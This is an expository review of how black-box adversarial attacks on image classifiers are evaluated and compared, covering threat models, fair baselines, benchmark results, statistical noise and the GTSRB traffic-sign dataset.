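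Confidence also saturates after a successful attack. *MixedNUTS* (2024) notes that a standard classifier's confidence in its wrong answer is already close to 1 under attack, so making the model more confident hardly changes that value. Two attacks that both reach a confidence of 0.999 may therefore have moved the logits by very different amounts.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) tested rounding earlier, as a defence against copying a model, on simpler classifiers. Attacks on two of the decision trees lost no accuracy until the scores were rounded to fewer than three decimals. An attacker could still copy a model using labels alone, but needed many more queries. An attacker who wants to alter an image can similarly switch to a decision-based attack.

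### Systems that reject uncertain answers

Confidence matters in practice when a system acts only on high-confidence predictions. For example, a system might accept a label with a probability of at least 0.90 and otherwise refer the image to a person. An attack that stops when the model predicts "yield" with a probability of 0.50 has succeeded by the usual definition, but the system would not act on that label. Dashtbani and colleagues give medicine as a field where decisions need high-confidence outputs.

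*One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2020) shows how much an attack's success rate can depend on the threshold. The victim model gives each tissue image a score for mitosis, or cell division. The attack changed one pixel in each of 3,749 images that the model had scored as mitosis and pushed 91% of them below 0.5, but only 24% below 0.05. It also raised 84% of 205 normal images above 0.5, but none above 0.95. A system that rejected every score between 0.05 and 0.95 would have stopped about three quarters of the successful attacks in the first group and all of them in the second.

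These attacks could change only one pixel, so the figures are not evidence that a threshold would stop a stronger attack. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) tested black-box attacks that target confidence, and one type often raised the victim models' average confidence close to 100%. An attacker can also try to cause rejections. Lowering the probability of a correct "stop" from 0.95 to 0.60 leaves the label unchanged but makes the system reject it.

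For such a system, the returned probability is the right quantity to measure, even if it is poorly calibrated, because the system compares it with its threshold. Researchers can count an attack as successful only if the label is wrong and its probability is at least 0.90, then plot the success rate against queries as usual. The mean wrong-class confidence would be less useful, since an average of 0.80 could come from attacks that all miss the threshold or from a mixture in which most pass it.

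## Comparing attacks that have different information

Researchers can calculate all these measures correctly and still compare two attacks unfairly, because one attacker may have information that the other lacks. An attacker who can practise on a classifier very similar to the victim model will usually need fewer queries, even with a worse algorithm.

### Four kinds of information

Suya and colleagues sort the 164 attacks in their survey by threat model, meaning what each attacker knows and can obtain. They use four axes:

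- Query access: whether the attacker can query the victim model before sending the final image. Someone who sends malware to a company, with no way to test it on the company's filter first, cannot. Neither can a transfer attacker.
- Detail of the answer: the label alone, the scores of the k most likely classes, or the scores of all classes.
- Quality of the attacker's own data: whether it overlaps completely, partly or not at all with the kind of data the victim model learned from. Overlap is partial if, for example, both sets contain photographs of dogs but only one labels them by breed.
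- Quantity of that data: whether the attacker has enough to train a useful surrogate. No fixed number applies, but one possible test is whether the surrogate's accuracy comes within a chosen margin of the victim model's.

The amount of detail in the model's answer matters only to attackers with query access, so the axes give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them, including every combination in which the attacker has plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the victim model's training data. This may be the most realistic case, since anyone can collect roughly similar images from the internet but few attackers can sample from a company's private training data.

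Many attackers need no data of their own, because they can download a classifier someone else has trained. The survey treats these pretrained surrogates as a sub-axis. It records the attacker's data as zero and judges quality by the data used to train the downloaded model. In ImageNet experiments, the surrogate and the victim model were usually trained on the same images, which counts as complete overlap. A real attacker's surrogate may have less overlap with the victim's training data.

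The table places some familiar attacks on these axes.

| Attack | Queries before the final image | Answer used | Data or surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMI-FGSM (transfer) | no | none | pretrained surrogate, complete overlap |
| RayS, HopSkipJump | yes | label | none |
| Papernot and colleagues' attack | yes | label | a few images, complete overlap |
| NES, top-k version | yes | top k scores | none |
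| SimBA, Square Attack | yes | all scores | none |
| BASES, ODS-RGF | yes | all scores | pretrained surrogates, complete overlap |

An attacker can sometimes turn one kind of information into another. For example, an attacker with enough data can train a surrogate model. An attacker with query access can also train one, but this requires set-up queries.

### The argument for equal information

Suya and colleagues argue that researchers should compare attacks only within the same threat model. Their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

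1. An attacker uses whatever information is available.
2. To that attacker, a new method is worth only what it gains over the best alternative that uses the same information.
3. An attack without some of that information is usually not the best alternative, because the attacker could have added the information to it.
4. Beating such an attack therefore does not show that the new method has any merit.

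The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because adding information to an old attack can take substantial work. Researchers can hardly be expected to improve every rival attack before publishing, but it is reasonable to expect them to try simple combinations of parts that others have already published.

An attacker can always ignore information, so an attack that needs less of it is a fair baseline for one that needs more. If a new method that uses surrogates performs worse than one that doesn't, the result counts against the new method, but if it performs better, the surrogates may explain the improvement.

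The same reasoning applies to data. An attack designed for a handful of images will also run with a million, so Suya and colleagues recommend using it as a baseline for attacks that need large datasets. They also recommend using large-dataset attacks as baselines for attacks designed for little data, and want researchers to vary the amount of data and report how the results change.

### Square Attack with surrogates

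To test their argument, Suya and colleagues re-examined ODS-RGF, a score-based attack that estimates the victim model's gradient. It tests varied directions taken from the gradients of its surrogate models, rather than purely random ones. The paper that introduced ODS-RGF had compared it with Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, and ODS-RGF had performed better.

Hybrid-Square, the new attack in the comparison, is simple. For each image, the attacker builds an adversarial example on the surrogates and tries it on the victim model. If this fails, the attacker runs Square Attack on the image. The test followed the original paper's set-up, with four surrogates available.

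| Attack | Surrogates used | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | none | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | four | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF's lead over Square Attack splits into two parts:

2,317 − 1,242 = (2,317 − 117) + (117 − 1,242)

1,075 = 2,200 − 1,125

The left side is the saving that would be attributed to ODS-RGF in a comparison with plain Square Attack. The first bracket is the saving from using the surrogates in a simple way, and the second is the further effect of using ODS-RGF, a loss of 1,125 queries. ODS-RGF's failed attacks don't explain this loss, because counting them at the full query budget could only raise its mean.

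Hybrid-Square could have served as a baseline when ODS-RGF appeared, because it follows an idea that some of the same researchers had already published.

The low mean probably comes from images that took a single query. Suppose the transfer step uses one query per image, and Square Attack averages its usual 2,317 queries on the images where the transfer fails. The transfer must then have worked on about 95% of the images, because 1 + 0.05 × 2,317 is about 117. If the surrogates had produced images that fooled the victim model only half the time, the mean would be about 1,160. If they had never worked, it would be 2,318, so trying the transfer first risks only one extra query per image.

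The test is less informative about which search is better after transfer fails, because Hybrid-Square had a transfer step and ODS-RGF did not. If ODS-RGF had the same step and then needed its usual 1,242 queries on the remaining 5% of images, its mean would be about 63, lower than Hybrid-Square's. This is only an illustration, since the images that resist transfer may be unusually hard. A fair test of the two searches would start both from the same transferred images. Suya and colleagues call their experiment preliminary, but it does refute the claim that ODS-RGF, as published, made the best use of its surrogates.

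### When the victim model returns only a few scores

Returning scores for only the most likely classes hardly hinders an untargeted SimBA attack, because the true class has the highest score until the attack succeeds. Square Attack usually uses the margin between the true class's score and the next highest, so it needs at least the top two scores.

Targeted attacks are harder when a service returns only the top label and its probability. For example, if the service returns "stop, 0.90" and the attacker wants "speed limit 80", a change that raises the probability of "speed limit 80" from 0.001 to 0.01 is progress, but the attacker can't see it.

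The top-k version of NES, by Ilyas and colleagues, avoids this problem by starting from an image of the target class. The attacker gradually changes it into the original photograph while keeping the target class among the returned scores. This was the only attack in the survey designed for this kind of access.

Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack in the same way. NES's rule for when to move closer to the original image did not work for Square Attack, so they replaced it with a threshold that halves after ten unsuccessful iterations in a row. They then gave both attacks only the top class's score and a limit of 100,000 queries. They compared these with SignFlip, a decision-based attack that shrinks the change to the image and randomly flips the signs of parts of that change.

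The adapted Square Attack did much better than NES as the number of queries grew. SignFlip, which used only the label, beat the adapted Square Attack at most query counts.

The result means that the existing top-k attacks waste the extra information in the score. An attacker who receives a label and a score can run SignFlip and ignore the score, so the best possible attack with both can't be worse than the best possible attack with the label alone. The potential gain from using scores is large. With 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks that received all the scores succeeded almost every time.

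Compared with NES alone, the adapted Square Attack would have looked like clear progress. Researchers who propose a top-k attack therefore need to include a decision-based attack among their baselines.

"Top-k" can also describe the attacker's goal. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that changes all of the K highest predictions. An untargeted attack must push the true class out of the top K, and a targeted one must fill those places with K chosen classes. If the victim model gives a stop sign 0.50 for "yield" and 0.45 for "stop", an ordinary untargeted attack has succeeded, but one with K = 2 has not.

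GSBA^K estimates a gradient from the returned probabilities and follows it from the original image to the decision boundary. It estimates the gradient again at the boundary, then searches along a semicircle for a boundary point closer to the original. In a targeted attack, it tries to raise the lowest probability among the chosen classes, because the attack fails if any of them is missing.

The GSBA^K attacker sees the probabilities of all classes and has no surrogate, so this work does not fill the gap that the SignFlip experiment exposed. Its baseline does follow the equal-information rule. Reza and colleagues gave Square Attack the same access and adapted it to the same goal, which is fairer than comparing GSBA^K with an attack designed to change only the top label.

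### Do surrogate attacks learn from their queries?

Several surrogate attacks use the victim model's outputs to improve their surrogates. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues introduce BASES, which builds an adversarial example on a weighted group of surrogates, queries the victim model, adjusts the weights according to the output and repeats the process. They designed it to avoid the hundreds of queries that earlier combinations of transfer and query attacks needed.

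An attack can reach a high success rate after a few queries even if adjusting the weights didn't help. Suppose each new candidate image has an independent 30% chance of fooling the victim model. An attacker who tries ten of them has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of succeeding at least once, without learning anything from the first nine answers. Real candidates for the same image are less independent, but repeated tries still help.

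*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly by comparing eight published attacks with baselines that never adjust the surrogates. One baseline weights every surrogate equally and queries the victim model only to check whether the current image works.

The benchmark's 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fall into three groups. In the homogeneous settings, the surrogates have architectures similar to the victim model's. In the heterogeneous settings, they come from different architecture families. The last group uses victim models trained to resist attacks. Query budgets are the same throughout.

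Refining the weights never did better than keeping them equal, and attackers who only checked for success did better than those who also adjusted their surrogates. Brau and colleagues report that the published attacks did worse than the baselines in every scenario. Success rates were high when the surrogates were similar to the victim model and fell sharply when they came from other families, so most of the gains came from this similarity.

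Two attacks with "access to surrogates" can have unequal information even though they belong to the same category in the survey. The eight attacks used between 3 and 20 surrogates each, with BASES using the most. A fair comparison gives every attack the same surrogates, trained the same way, and states how often a plain transfer from them succeeds.

### Why another benchmark favours surrogates

Surrogate-assisted attacks did best in BlackboxBench, which may seem to conflict with these findings. The two winners, MCG and CISA, both use surrogates, as do the other leading score-based attacks, PRGF, BASES and CG-Attack. Zheng and colleagues conclude that combining surrogates with queries is the most promising approach. Their ranking compares these attacks directly with SimBA and Square Attack, which had no surrogates.

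The two benchmarks measure different things, as the table shows.

| Comparison | What differs between the attacks | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| MCG and Square Attack | surrogates and method | both effects together |
| Hybrid-Square and Square Attack | a transfer step | the value of surrogates, used simply |
| Hybrid-Square and ODS-RGF | method | the value of the method |
| Refined and equal weights | use of the answers | the value of refinement |

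Both sets of results can be correct, because surrogates can save many queries even if refining them saves no more. BlackboxBench doesn't show how much of MCG's lead would remain if Hybrid-Square used the same surrogates.

The finding about refinement may not extend to every attack either. BASES and Subspace Attack appear in both benchmarks, but the eight attacks that Brau and colleagues tested do not include MCG, PRGF, CG-Attack or CISA. MCG's refinement also goes beyond adjusting weights, because it retrains its surrogate on the victim model's earlier outputs, adapts an image generator to the task and passes the results to an existing attack. In targeted tests against defended models, its success rate was only 10 to 15% lower than against the ordinary ResNet-50. This is some evidence that more thorough refinement can work, though the test did not include a baseline that used the same surrogates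 without retraining.

The benchmarks agree that resemblance between the surrogate and victim models matters. Zheng and colleagues tested 144 pairs of surrogate and victim models from four architecture families. Adversarial examples transferred fairly well within each family and unevenly between families. Whether two models shared a basic design did not reliably predict transfer, which was high between ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer.

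Training mattered more than architecture. Transfer between ordinary and adversarially trained models was extremely low. With one transfer method, the best surrogate for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was an adversarially trained ConvNeXt rather than an ordinary ResNet-50. An attacker who knows the victim's architecture but not how it was trained may therefore choose the wrong surrogate.

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) likewise argue in *RobustBlack* that researchers have tested recent black-box attacks mainly against weak defences. Results from easily fooled victim models may overstate how much surrogates help against more robust victims.

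### What a defender can learn from unequal comparisons

Someone who runs a classifier might reply that equal information matters only to researchers comparing algorithms. A defender wants to know how few queries an attacker needs to succeed, regardless of whether that efficiency comes from the surrogate or the search, so MCG's lead over Square Attack is a useful warning.

The reply is right about this purpose. Comparisons across threat models can show how much a piece of information is worth to attackers, which helps a defender decide whether to return scores or build on a public model. But the comparison has to be between the best attacks on each side:

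C(I) = the lowest cost of any known attack that needs no more than information I

value of extra information = C(without it) − C(with it)

C can never rise when attackers receive more information, because they can ignore it. A defender who compared only SignFlip with the top-k version of NES would wrongly conclude that returning a score makes the model safer. The formula includes SignFlip on both sides, so the score's value to the attacker cannot be negative.

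In the test by Suya and colleagues, Square Attack needed 2,317 queries and Hybrid-Square needed 117, so the four surrogates reduced the number of queries by a factor of about 20. For a defender whose model resembles public ones, 117 is a better estimate of the queries an attacker would need than the 1,242 for ODS-RGF. It would be too pessimistic for a model trained on unusual private data, because an attacker may have no good surrogate for it. C covers only known attacks, and a better one could lower these figures, so a high query count today does not guarantee safety.

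The defender needs the curve of success rate against number of queries as well as the mean. The earlier calculation suggests that about 95% of Hybrid-Square's successes took a single query. If so, blocking every sender after 100 queries would prevent very few of those successes.

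## Victim models, image samples and code

Attacks that use the same information can still score differently across papers because the researchers attacked different classifiers, chose different images or ran different code. BlackboxBench, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, gives some idea of how much each choice matters.

Its 2025 version covers 29 query-based attacks, 16 score-based and 13 decision-based. The researchers ran them on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The victim models were six CIFAR-10 classifiers, two adversarially trained, and eight ImageNet classifiers, three adversarially trained. Attacks ran in up to four settings: untargeted or targeted, with an L2 or an L-infinity limit. On ImageNet the limits were 3 for L2 and 0.03 for L-infinity. The runs produced 1,618 evaluations, each with a success rate and a mean and median query count.

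BlackboxBench has no single score, so ranking attacks takes judgement when one has a higher success rate but another uses fewer queries. CISA and MCG did best overall, and PRGF came close to MCG on ResNet-50. Among the attacks that search at random, RayS was the best decision-based attack and Square Attack the best score-based one. SignHunter did best among the score-based attacks that estimate gradients without a surrogate.

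Most of these results are plotted on graphs, with few exact figures. Zheng and colleagues write that MCG and three other attacks that use surrogates do better than the rest at every perturbation limit. At the smallest limit, however, MCG only matched Square Attack's success rate of 31%, and Moon and colleagues' attack reached 27%.

### The victim model

Zheng and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on five ordinary ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 10,000 queries. For most attacks, ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16 were harder to fool than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. For some, including Sign-OPT, Bandits and Moon and colleagues' attack, Inception-V3 was about as hard to fool as ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16, or harder. Because the victims' order of difficulty varies with the attack, the gap between two attacks depends on which victim is used.

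The researchers measured difficulty by the ratio discussed earlier, the mean query count of successful attacks divided by the success rate, which undercounts the queries spent on failed attacks. Suppose an attack averages 600 queries per successful run on each of two victims, but fools one on 98% of images and the other on 50%. The ratios are 612 and 1,200, so the second victim appears about twice as hard to attack. If each failed run counts as 10,000 queries, the totals per success are 804 and 10,600, which makes the second victim about 13 times as hard.

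In targeted tests, attacks on adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 used about as many queries as attacks on the ordinary version, but succeeded much less often. Zheng and colleagues report that attacks on ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16 used more queries and succeeded less often than attacks on ResNet-50, so counting the full query budget for each failed attack would increase the difference in queries.

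It is less clear that architecture caused the difference, because ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16 are also the most accurate of the five classifiers, at 83.62% and 81.07%, compared with 76.13% for ResNet-50 and 74.22% for VGG-19. (The ConvNeXt accuracy is for the "Small" version, while the text on difficulty refers to "Tiny".) The classifiers' training may also differ.

The image sets differ too, because attacks start only from images that the classifier labels correctly. At these accuracies, about 836 of 1,000 images would be usable for ConvNeXt and 761 for ResNet-50. A fairer test would use only the images that all five classifiers label correctly.

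The attacks' results differed more on defended victim models. In targeted tests on defended versions of ResNet-50, RayS and SignFlip succeeded on more than 70% of images, while three attacks built on HopSkipJump reached about 40%. OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image, so they had no mean query count. One of the defences, which adds random noise to each input, mainly raised the number of queries and lowered the success rate only slightly.

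Describing a victim model only as "adversarially trained" is also too vague. The benchmark includes one ResNet-50 trained to resist L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 and another trained to resist changes of up to only 1/255. The attacks' limit of 0.03 (7.65/255) is just below the first model's training limit and more than seven times the second's.

Transfer attacks depend even more on the victim. On the BlackboxBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, the basic transfer attack I-FGSM, with VGG-19 as the surrogate, has a success rate of 55.7% on WRN-28-10, 10.5% on PyramidNet and 4.3% on an adversarially trained WRN-28-10. The published mean of 42.9% includes the 98.5% success rate on VGG-19 itself, where the attacker has the gradient. Without that figure, the mean is 36.0%.

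The choice of victim model can also change which attack ranks higher. With the same surrogate, the transfer attack GhostNet does better than RAP, another transfer attack, on WRN-28-10 (74.1% vs. 70.4%) but worse on PyramidNet (14.6% vs. 16.8%).

### The sample of images

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the choice of images matters by drawing five random sets from ImageNet's validation data, each with one image per class. The attacks ranked in the same order as in the main results, and their success rates and mean query counts changed little from set to set. Results for individual images varied widely, even within one class.

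Averaging explains both findings. Let A_c be the result for an image drawn at random from class c, either success (1 or 0) or a query count. If the draws from the C classes are independent, then

variance of the average = (sum of the variances of A_c) / C²

If each image's result lies between 0 and M, its standard deviation is at most M/2, and the standard deviation of the average over C images is at most M / (2√C). With 1,000 images, this limit is 1.6 percentage points for the success rate and, with a budget of 10,000 queries per image, 158 queries for the mean query count. With 100 images, the limits are 5 points and 500 queries. These are worst cases, and the results of a strong attack vary much less.

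Other datasets may be less stable. The formula assumes independent images, but GTSRB has 30 images of each physical sign. Every ImageNet set contained exactly one image of each class, whereas the mix of classes varies between random samples from a dataset with classes of unequal size. This adds variation when some classes are harder than others. Many studies also use far fewer than 1,000 images.

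All five sets came from ImageNet, so the test measures only how the choice of images within one dataset affects the ranking. The ranking may not hold for a dataset with a different image resolution or number of classes. Researchers who use another dataset can repeat the test by drawing several samples from it and checking whether the attacks rank in the same order on each.

### Images that are hard for every attack

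Much of the variation in difficulty between images is common to all attacks. Zheng and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries around hard and easy images to find out why some images resist every attack on ResNet-50. The hard images lay far from any boundary, while the easy ones lay close to a boundary or among many small regions belonging to different classes. A longer distance takes more steps to cross, and an attack with a fixed perturbation limit may not be able to cross it.

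The plots support this explanation but don't prove it. Each shows a flat slice through a space with about 150,000 dimensions, and the nearest boundary may lie outside the slice. A stronger test would measure each image's distance to the boundary with a good white-box attack, then check how well that distance predicts the query count.

Distance also can't explain every failure. Zheng and colleagues note that NES fails on some images where PGD, a white-box attack, succeeds. PGD computes the gradient exactly, while NES can only estimate it, so NES may miss a boundary that is within reach. When a black-box attack fails on an image where a white-box attack succeeds within the same limit, the failure comes from the search. If both attacks fail, there may be no adversarial example within that limit.

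A small change in the share of hard images can shift the average query count considerably. If an attack needs 200 queries on easy images and 4,000 on hard ones, its mean is 580 when 10% of the images are hard and 960 when 20% are. Two papers could report these different means for the same attack on the same victim model because their image samples differ.

### Default settings, resizing and random seeds

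Zheng and colleagues used the settings recommended in each attack's original paper where they could, and searched for reasonable values where the paper gave none. The settings are almost the same for both datasets, although CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels and ImageNet images are 224 by 224.

Some of the benchmark's attack settings scale with image size, while others are fixed. The first squares in Square Attack cover 5% of the image, which is about 50 by 50 pixels on ImageNet and 7 by 7 on CIFAR-10. SimBA starts with a 28 by 28 block of low-frequency wave patterns on both datasets. That block contains 1.6% of all the patterns in an ImageNet image but 77% of those in a CIFAR-10 image, so SimBA loses most of the benefit of starting with smooth patterns on CIFAR-10. A poor result there could come from the setting rather than the algorithm.

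Published settings can also contain mistakes. The benchmark's table gives one of SignHunter's settings as 12.75 in seven columns and 30 in the eighth, which looks like a copying error. Anyone rerunning the attack from the table would need the code to check whether it is one.

Resizing images also changes the task. Zheng and colleagues attacked ImageNet photographs at seven sizes, from 32 by 32 to 400 by 400, and attacks succeeded less often on the smaller ones. This is partly because an L-infinity limit allows less total change when there are fewer pixels. At a limit of 0.03, the largest possible L2 distance is 11.6 for a 224-by-224 colour image and 1.7 for a 32-by-32 one.

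The victim model also labels fewer of the shrunken photographs correctly. Zheng and colleagues consider this harmless for query-based attacks because their success rate excludes mislabelled images. But the remaining images may be unusually clear and harder to attack, so the lower success rates could partly reflect a different sample.

Random seeds add further variation. An example configuration in the BlackboxBench code fixes the seed at 0, which makes a run repeatable but doesn't show how much the result depends on that seed. If researchers run an attack R times on each of N images, then

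variance of the mean = (σ_image² + σ_seed² / R) / N

Here σ_image is the standard deviation between images and σ_seed is the standard deviation between runs on the same image. If σ_image is 1,000 queries and σ_seed is 500, one run on each of 100 images gives a mean with a standard error of 112 queries. Five runs on each image reduce the standard error only to 102, while spreading the same 500 runs over 500 images reduces it to 50. Adding images therefore usually reduces the error in an attack's estimated mean more than adding seeds does.

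### Different code for the same attack

Zheng and colleagues rebuilt the attacks in a common framework, so that only the core of each attack differs. This removes many accidental differences, but it makes the results depend on how faithfully the new code follows the original.

The best measurements of such differences come from white-box attacks. In *AttackBench* (2025), Cinà, Rony and colleagues compared 102 versions of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original code. Each version could make at most 2,000 passes through the victim model per image, counting forward passes, which compute the output, and backward passes, which compute the gradient.

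They scored each version by its "optimality", measured against the smallest successful change any version made to each image. A version that always matches this minimum scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within the range of these distances scores 0%. The table shows two comparisons for APGD, an attack that follows the gradient and adjusts its own step size. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

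| Test | Version | Optimality | Difference in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1 | original | 90.9% | one random start |
| CIFAR-10, L1 | ART library | 26% | five random starts |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | AdvLib library | 97% | different default objective |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | original | 39.1% | the original objective |

Neither gap has anything to do with the idea behind APGD. The ART version spent its budget on repeated starts and ran out before it could look for smaller changes. On ImageNet, the library did much better than the original code, so using the original is not always safer. (The paper also gives 95.9% and 36.2% for these two versions under the L2 norm, but one of its tables lists them as performing alike.)

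Versions can also differ in how much computation a single step takes. In the CIFAR-10 tests under the L2 norm, the Foolbox version of the DeepFool attack used 255 backward passes and the ART version used 1,341, with about the same number of forward passes. The ART version still had lower optimality, at 32.3% compared with 40.6%. Other versions crashed, in one case whenever the attack failed to find a misclassified starting point for every image in a batch.

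These percentages do not apply to black-box attacks, which AttackBench does not yet cover. The same causes could easily affect black-box attacks too, since their implementations can also differ in the number of restarts, the objective or the number of queries per step. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, advise checking an implementation carefully before relying on it. A simple check for a black-box attack is to reproduce a result from the original paper before starting the comparison.

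AttackBench also places its own counter around the victim model, so it records every call even when the attack's code misreports the total, which is a common problem. This lets the benchmark keep the best adversarial example found within the budget. Many implementations return only the last one, which may be worse.

### Comparing two attacks image by image

Some images are harder to attack than others, which adds noise when comparing two attacks. Researchers can remove much of this noise by running both attacks on the same images and analysing the difference in queries for each image. The table shows invented query counts for two attacks that succeed on every image.

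| Image | Attack A | Attack B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| 2 | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| 3 | 300 | 330 | −30 |
| 4 | 900 | 700 | 200 |
| 5 | 2,400 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Mean | 754 | 634 | 120 |

If the two columns came from different images, the standard error of the 120-query gap would be about 567 queries, because either attack might have drawn more of the hard images. The standard error of the five paired differences is only 81. Matching this with separate samples would take about 49 times as many images. (Five images are still too few to show that B is better.)

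In general, for N images,

variance of the gap = (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) / N

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two attacks' query counts and ρ is the correlation between them. With separate samples, ρ is zero. With shared images, ρ is usually positive, because images that are hard for one attack tend to be hard for the other. Pairing helps little if the attacks struggle with different images.

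Success rates benefit in the same way. Suppose attack A fools 900 of 1,000 images and attack B fools 880. If A alone fools 25 images and B alone fools 5, the two-point gap has a standard error of about 0.5 points and is unlikely to be due to chance. If A alone fools 110 and B alone fools 90, the standard error is 1.4 points and the gap could easily be due to chance. The success rates are the same in both cases, so readers also need to know how many images each attack alone fools.

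If an attack fails on an image, researchers can record the full query budget as the query count for that image, but the caveat about the budget-charged mean applies too.

Pairing does not remove the variation from random seeds, because each attack still makes its own random choices. Once the differences between images have mostly cancelled out, this variation can make up much of what remains. Repeated runs on each image are therefore more useful for comparing attacks than for estimating a single attack's mean.

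The comparison also requires matching results from separate runs. Cinà and colleagues label each result with a hash, a short code computed from the image, so results can be matched even if two attacks process the images in different orders. If researchers published query counts with these hashes, a later team could compare a new attack with an old one image by image without rerunning the old one, provided both teams used the same victim model, limits and budget.

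## The GTSRB dataset and why attack researchers use it

Most published query counts come from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but researchers who attack traffic sign classifiers usually use the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). A team from Ruhr University Bochum and the University of Copenhagen built it for a 2011 sign recognition competition.

### From driving video to 51,840 images

The images come from about 10 hours of video, which the team filmed from a car in Germany in March, October and November 2010. They drove on different types of road, always in daylight. As Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues explain in *Man vs. Computer*, they labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes. (An earlier paper by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, gives about 133,000 images for the same number of signs.) They then applied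 three rules:

1. Drop every sign with fewer than 30 images.
2. Drop every class with fewer than nine signs.
3. For each remaining sign, keep 30 images at equal intervals.

This left 1,728 signs in 43 classes, with 30 images of each sign and 51,840 images in all.

The images of one sign, taken as the car drove past it, form a track. Before filtering, tracks had between 5 and 250 images, depending mainly on the car's speed. Without the third rule, stop signs and other signs common in slow traffic would have filled the dataset with nearly identical pictures. The team kept 30 images per track instead of one because a sign's appearance changes as the car approaches, from small and coarse at a distance to sometimes blurred up close.

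The camera recorded 25 frames a second, so a sign had to be in view for about 1.2 seconds to produce the 30 images the first rule requires. GTSRB therefore leaves out signs that were in view only briefly.

The signs measure between 15×15 and 222×193 pixels, and each image includes a border of 10%, with a minimum of 5 pixels. The official download page, GTSRB's *Dataset*, gives 15×15 as the smallest size for a whole image, which must be a mistake if the smallest sign is that size and has a border. Most classifiers need images of one size, so researchers usually rescale the images, often to 32×32 or 48×48 pixels.

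Class sizes are very unequal. The average class has about 1,200 images, but a class needed only nine signs, or 270 images, to stay in the dataset. Speed limit signs make up about a third of the total, so an attack's success rate over all images depends heavily on its success rate on those signs.

### Training and test sets

The team split the dataset at random but kept all images of a physical sign in the same set and preserved the mix of classes. If images of the same sign were in both the training and test sets, a classifier could score well by recognising signs it was trained on.

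The competition had two rounds. In the first, held online in January 2011, some teams submitted so many results that they were in effect tuning their classifiers to the test set, and the organisers imposed a limit of ten submissions. After that round, the organisers merged its training and test images into the official training set for all later evaluations, according to the competition's news page, *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*. The final round, in August, used new test images, which teams had about 80 minutes to classify.

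| Set | Physical signs | Images | Use in the competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic training set | 888 | 26,640 | training, first round |
| Validation set | 419 | 12,569 | test, first round |
| Full training set (the two above) | 1,307 | 39,209 | training, final round |
| Test set | 421 | 12,630 | test, final round |

Each sign has a track of 30 images, so dividing the number of images by 30 gives the number of signs. The validation set should have 419 × 30 = 12,570 images, but one is missing, which is why *DARTS* (2018), a paper on attacks against sign classifiers, gives a total of 51,839 images instead of 51,840.

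The training files show which images belong to the same track. The organisers shuffled the test set and removed this information so that nobody could work out an image's class from other images of the same sign. A class with only nine signs has about two of them in the test set, so its 60 or so test images show just two physical signs.

### How accurately people and networks read the signs

Stallkamp and colleagues also measured how well people recognise the signs. In one experiment, 32 people each labelled about 400 test images, together covering every image once. They saw each image at its original size, enlarged, and enlarged with more contrast. Their average accuracy was 98.84%.

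Some participants may have received harder images than others, so the team ran a second experiment. Eight people labelled the same 500 validation images. The most accurate of them then labelled the entire test set over several sessions and got 99.22% right.

The table compares both results with entries from the official leaderboard, GTSRB's *Results*. The error counts are calculated from the accuracies.

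| Who or what classified the images | Accuracy | Errors on 12,630 images |
|---|---|---|
| Network with three spatial transformers | 99.71% | about 37 |
| Committee of 25 networks | 99.46% | 68 |
| Best individual person | 99.22% | about 99 |
| Average of 32 people | 98.84% | about 147 |
| Multi-scale network | 98.31% | about 213 |
| Random forest | 96.14% | about 488 |
| Linear classifier | 95.68% | about 546 |

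The committee won the 2011 competition by averaging the predictions of 25 convolutional networks. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, write that people made twice as many errors as their committee. That is true of the average person, but the best individual made only about one and a half times as many. This person misclassified about 30 more images than the committee, roughly the number in a single track.

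The comparison is also weak evidence about driving. More than 70% of the best individual's errors were on speed limit signs, especially at low resolution, and none were on signs larger than 45 pixels. A driver sees a sign for longer, in context, and can wait until it is close enough to read.

The network at the top of the leaderboard contains spatial transformers, components that learn to shift, rotate and rescale an image before the network classifies it. Its accuracy of 99.71% may no longer be the record, because GTSRB's organisers closed the leaderboard to new submissions in 2019.

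### Versions with different training sets

Many researchers download GTSRB through a software library instead of the official site, and the libraries do not all supply the official training set.

| Version | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 39,209 | included in training | 12,630 |
| PyTorch | apparently 26,640 | none | 12,630 |
| Hugging Face copy | 26,640 | none | 12,630 |
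| TensorFlow Datasets copy | 31,367 | 7,842 | 12,630 |

PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.datasets.gtsrb* loads the training images from an archive called "GTSRB-Training_fixed". The organisers corrected errors in the first-round annotations in January 2011, six months before they released the merged set, so that archive is almost certainly the corrected first-round one. A copy on Hugging Face has the same 26,640 training images, plus seven versions of the test set altered with, for example, noise, motion blur or JPEG compression.

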